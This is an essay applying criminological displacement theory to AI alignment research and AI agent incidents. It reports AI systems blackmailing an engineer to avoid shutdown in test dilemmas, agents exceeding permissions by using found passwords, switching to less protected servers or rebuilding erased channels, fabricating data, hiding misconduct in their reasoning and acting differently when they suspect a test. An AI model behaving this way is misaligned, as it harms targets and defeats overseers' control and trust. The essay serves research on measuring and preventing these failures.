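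Misbehaviour can also return later. This resembles displacement in time, when offenders wait for the police to leave, except that no one is waiting here. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues taught GPT-OSS-20B to follow wrong hints in multiple-choice questions, then trained it to ignore them. The share of correct answers that a hint could spoil fell from 70% to 6%, then rose to 11.5% after further training on unrelated reasoning problems. The test had only 200 questions, so the rise amounts to about five more wrong answers, and the share was still well below the 26% measured before the model was taught to follow hints.

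Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning hid misconduct without ending it.

### Good behaviour that spreads

Good behaviour can spread through training as well. OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. Its misalignment score on general questions unrelated to code fell to zero after only 120 examples. Given what Dubiński and colleagues found, it would be worth repeating the test with prompts that look like code before concluding that the misalignment is gone.

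Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would spread in this way. They used fictional dilemmas in which Claude works as an agent and could do something unethical to achieve its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on several kinds of conversation and measured how often it then misbehaved. A token is a word or part of a word:

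| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved its score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered other situations. In the formula's terms, the training had a direct effect but no diffusion of benefits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the wider problem remains but the test no longer reveals it.

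The conversations in which Claude advised users on their ethical problems worked better outside the test, even though they looked much less like it. Claude had no tools in them and nothing to gain. The model trained on them did best of all in the audits. The subject of the conversations wasn't enough on its own. The researchers first had Claude rewrite its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas was 19%.

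Documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. In one experiment they reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the researchers hadn't written the stories with blackmail in mind, so few can have resembled the test. In a smaller model, the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Documents worked for Anthropic but made matters worse for Jose and Stastny, who explain the difference by arguing that documents can create a new association but don't easily break an old one. Their model had presumably already learned from ordinary text that cheats tend to be bad characters. When they used documents to create a new association, between reward hacking and particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat adopted those views. Their explanation is plausible, but the two teams also used different models,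 documents and tests.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, which is compatible with these successes. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data, and the first and most obvious one hardly generalised. The advice conversations were the best set they tried, so they show what training can achieve rather than its usual result. The researchers also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

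### Agents that try another route

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and can detect when a step fails. If a website blocks a download, the agent may look for the file elsewhere, ask for help or try to break in. Its parameters don't change while it does this, so its response is much more like a burglar's response to a locked door than like anything that happens in training.

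The conditions for displacement therefore matter again. An agent can try again with little effort, and a computer on the internet offers many possible routes. The task gives the agent a motive until it finishes, runs out of time or has permission to stop. If several copies are working on the same problem, another may carry on when one is stopped.

Lemieux and Abouzeid, both at Georgetown University, applied criminological theories to 18 incidents from 2026 in which AI agents went beyond what people had allowed them to do. They call the agents deviant rather than criminal, because an agent can break a rule without the intent that a crime requires. Their main argument comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1938 that people improvise when society stresses a goal but blocks the approved ways of reaching it. In many of the incidents, an agent could not reach its goal in the permitted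 way and used another.

Some of the reported sequences also look like displacement. In one incident, agents rebuilt a shared message channel a few days after a reset had erased it. In another, an agent switched to a less protected server as soon as a security service blocked the main one. The timing suggests displacement, but nobody ran the same agents without the obstacle, so some might have tried the other route anyway.

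Routine activity theory helps show where a countermeasure might cause displacement. Lemieux and Abouzeid distinguish the handler, who controls the agent, from the guardian, who protects a target, and the place manager, who runs the environment in which the agent works. If a guardian secures one server, the agent can still try another. A handler who monitors everything the agent does can intervene whichever server the agent chooses, so displacement to another target should be less of a problem.

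Another of their remedies is to give agents credit for reporting that they can't complete a task by permitted means, so that they have less reason to look for a forbidden route. This resembles treating addiction instead of restricting one drug. It probably wouldn't prevent every incident. In one government evaluation, faulty instructions had left some agents with no permitted way to succeed, but others with correct instructions behaved the same way.

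### Checking for displacement after a countermeasure

Because blocked routes tend to produce new ones, Lemieux and Abouzeid propose accounting for displacement after every countermeasure. Developers are better placed to do this than the police, who can't run the same city twice. A developer can start 1,000 copies of an agent from the same point in an isolated test environment, close one route for half of them at random, and compare the results. They might look like this:

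| What the agent does | Route open (500 copies) | Route closed (500 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a password it found | 80 | 0 |
| Attacks another server | 20 | 50 |
| Stops and reports the problem | 400 | 450 |

Closing the route prevents 80 uses of a password but leads to 30 more attacks on another server, a displacement rate of 37.5%. If the two acts are equally harmful, the net benefit is the same as preventing 50 password uses. If an attack is three times as harmful, the 30 attacks do as much harm as 90 password uses, which is more than the countermeasure prevents, and the developer should secure the other server before closing the route.

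The test would miss any route its designers had left out of the environment, so someone would also have to read the records of what the agents tried. Agents also sometimes behave differently when they infer that they are being tested, so the developer could look for the same shift in records from ordinary use. A before-and-after comparison is less reliable there, but the agents have less reason to suspect a test.

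The same approach works for training. A developer can train several copies of a model with a correction and several without it, then compare them on many kinds of behaviour, including in contexts that resemble the training data. Using several copies matters because identical training can produce different results, as it did with the reframing instructions.

### Where the offender analogy fails

It is hard to know why an agent did something, even when it writes out its reasoning. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat this reasoning as an account of the act, like people's excuses and justifications, rather than a reliable report of a motive. One developer at first attributed several incidents mainly to a faulty test setup, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Six weeks later it concluded that the models had been biased towards believing they were in one. This changed the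 explanation for the incidents, but not which models were held responsible.

The analogy with crime is also weak on deterrence. A thief avoids a patrolled street because he could go to prison, but the consequences of an AI agent's actions fall on the developer and the victims rather than on the agent. In one set of experiments, a model attacked much less often when there were visible signs that the attack was unauthorised. This shows that warnings can work, but it doesn't show that the model feared punishment.

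Delay may also achieve less with AI agents than with people, because an obstacle that takes an hour to get round will do little to stop an agent that can keep trying all day. Some of the best results in criminology and suicide prevention came from obstacles that outlasted a brief impulse. In several of the incidents, however, the agents kept going for 10 to 34 hours, and Lemieux and Abouzeid note that this is the opposite of how the impulsive offender behaves in some theories of crime.

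As with misuse, the known incidents can't be used to calculate a displacement rate, because there are no matching records of agents that met an obstacle and gave up. Only the government evaluation reported its number of runs. Agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, but internet access was deliberately enabled and some of the usual safeguards were disabled, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

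Lemieux and Abouzeid also acknowledge that technical explanations fit much of the evidence equally well. An agent that invents data after failing to find any may be an example of Merton's improvisation, or its training may have rewarded confident answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give agents the same task with and without a permitted way to complete it. If agents fabricate just as often when honest work would succeed, the lack of a permitted way isn't the cause.
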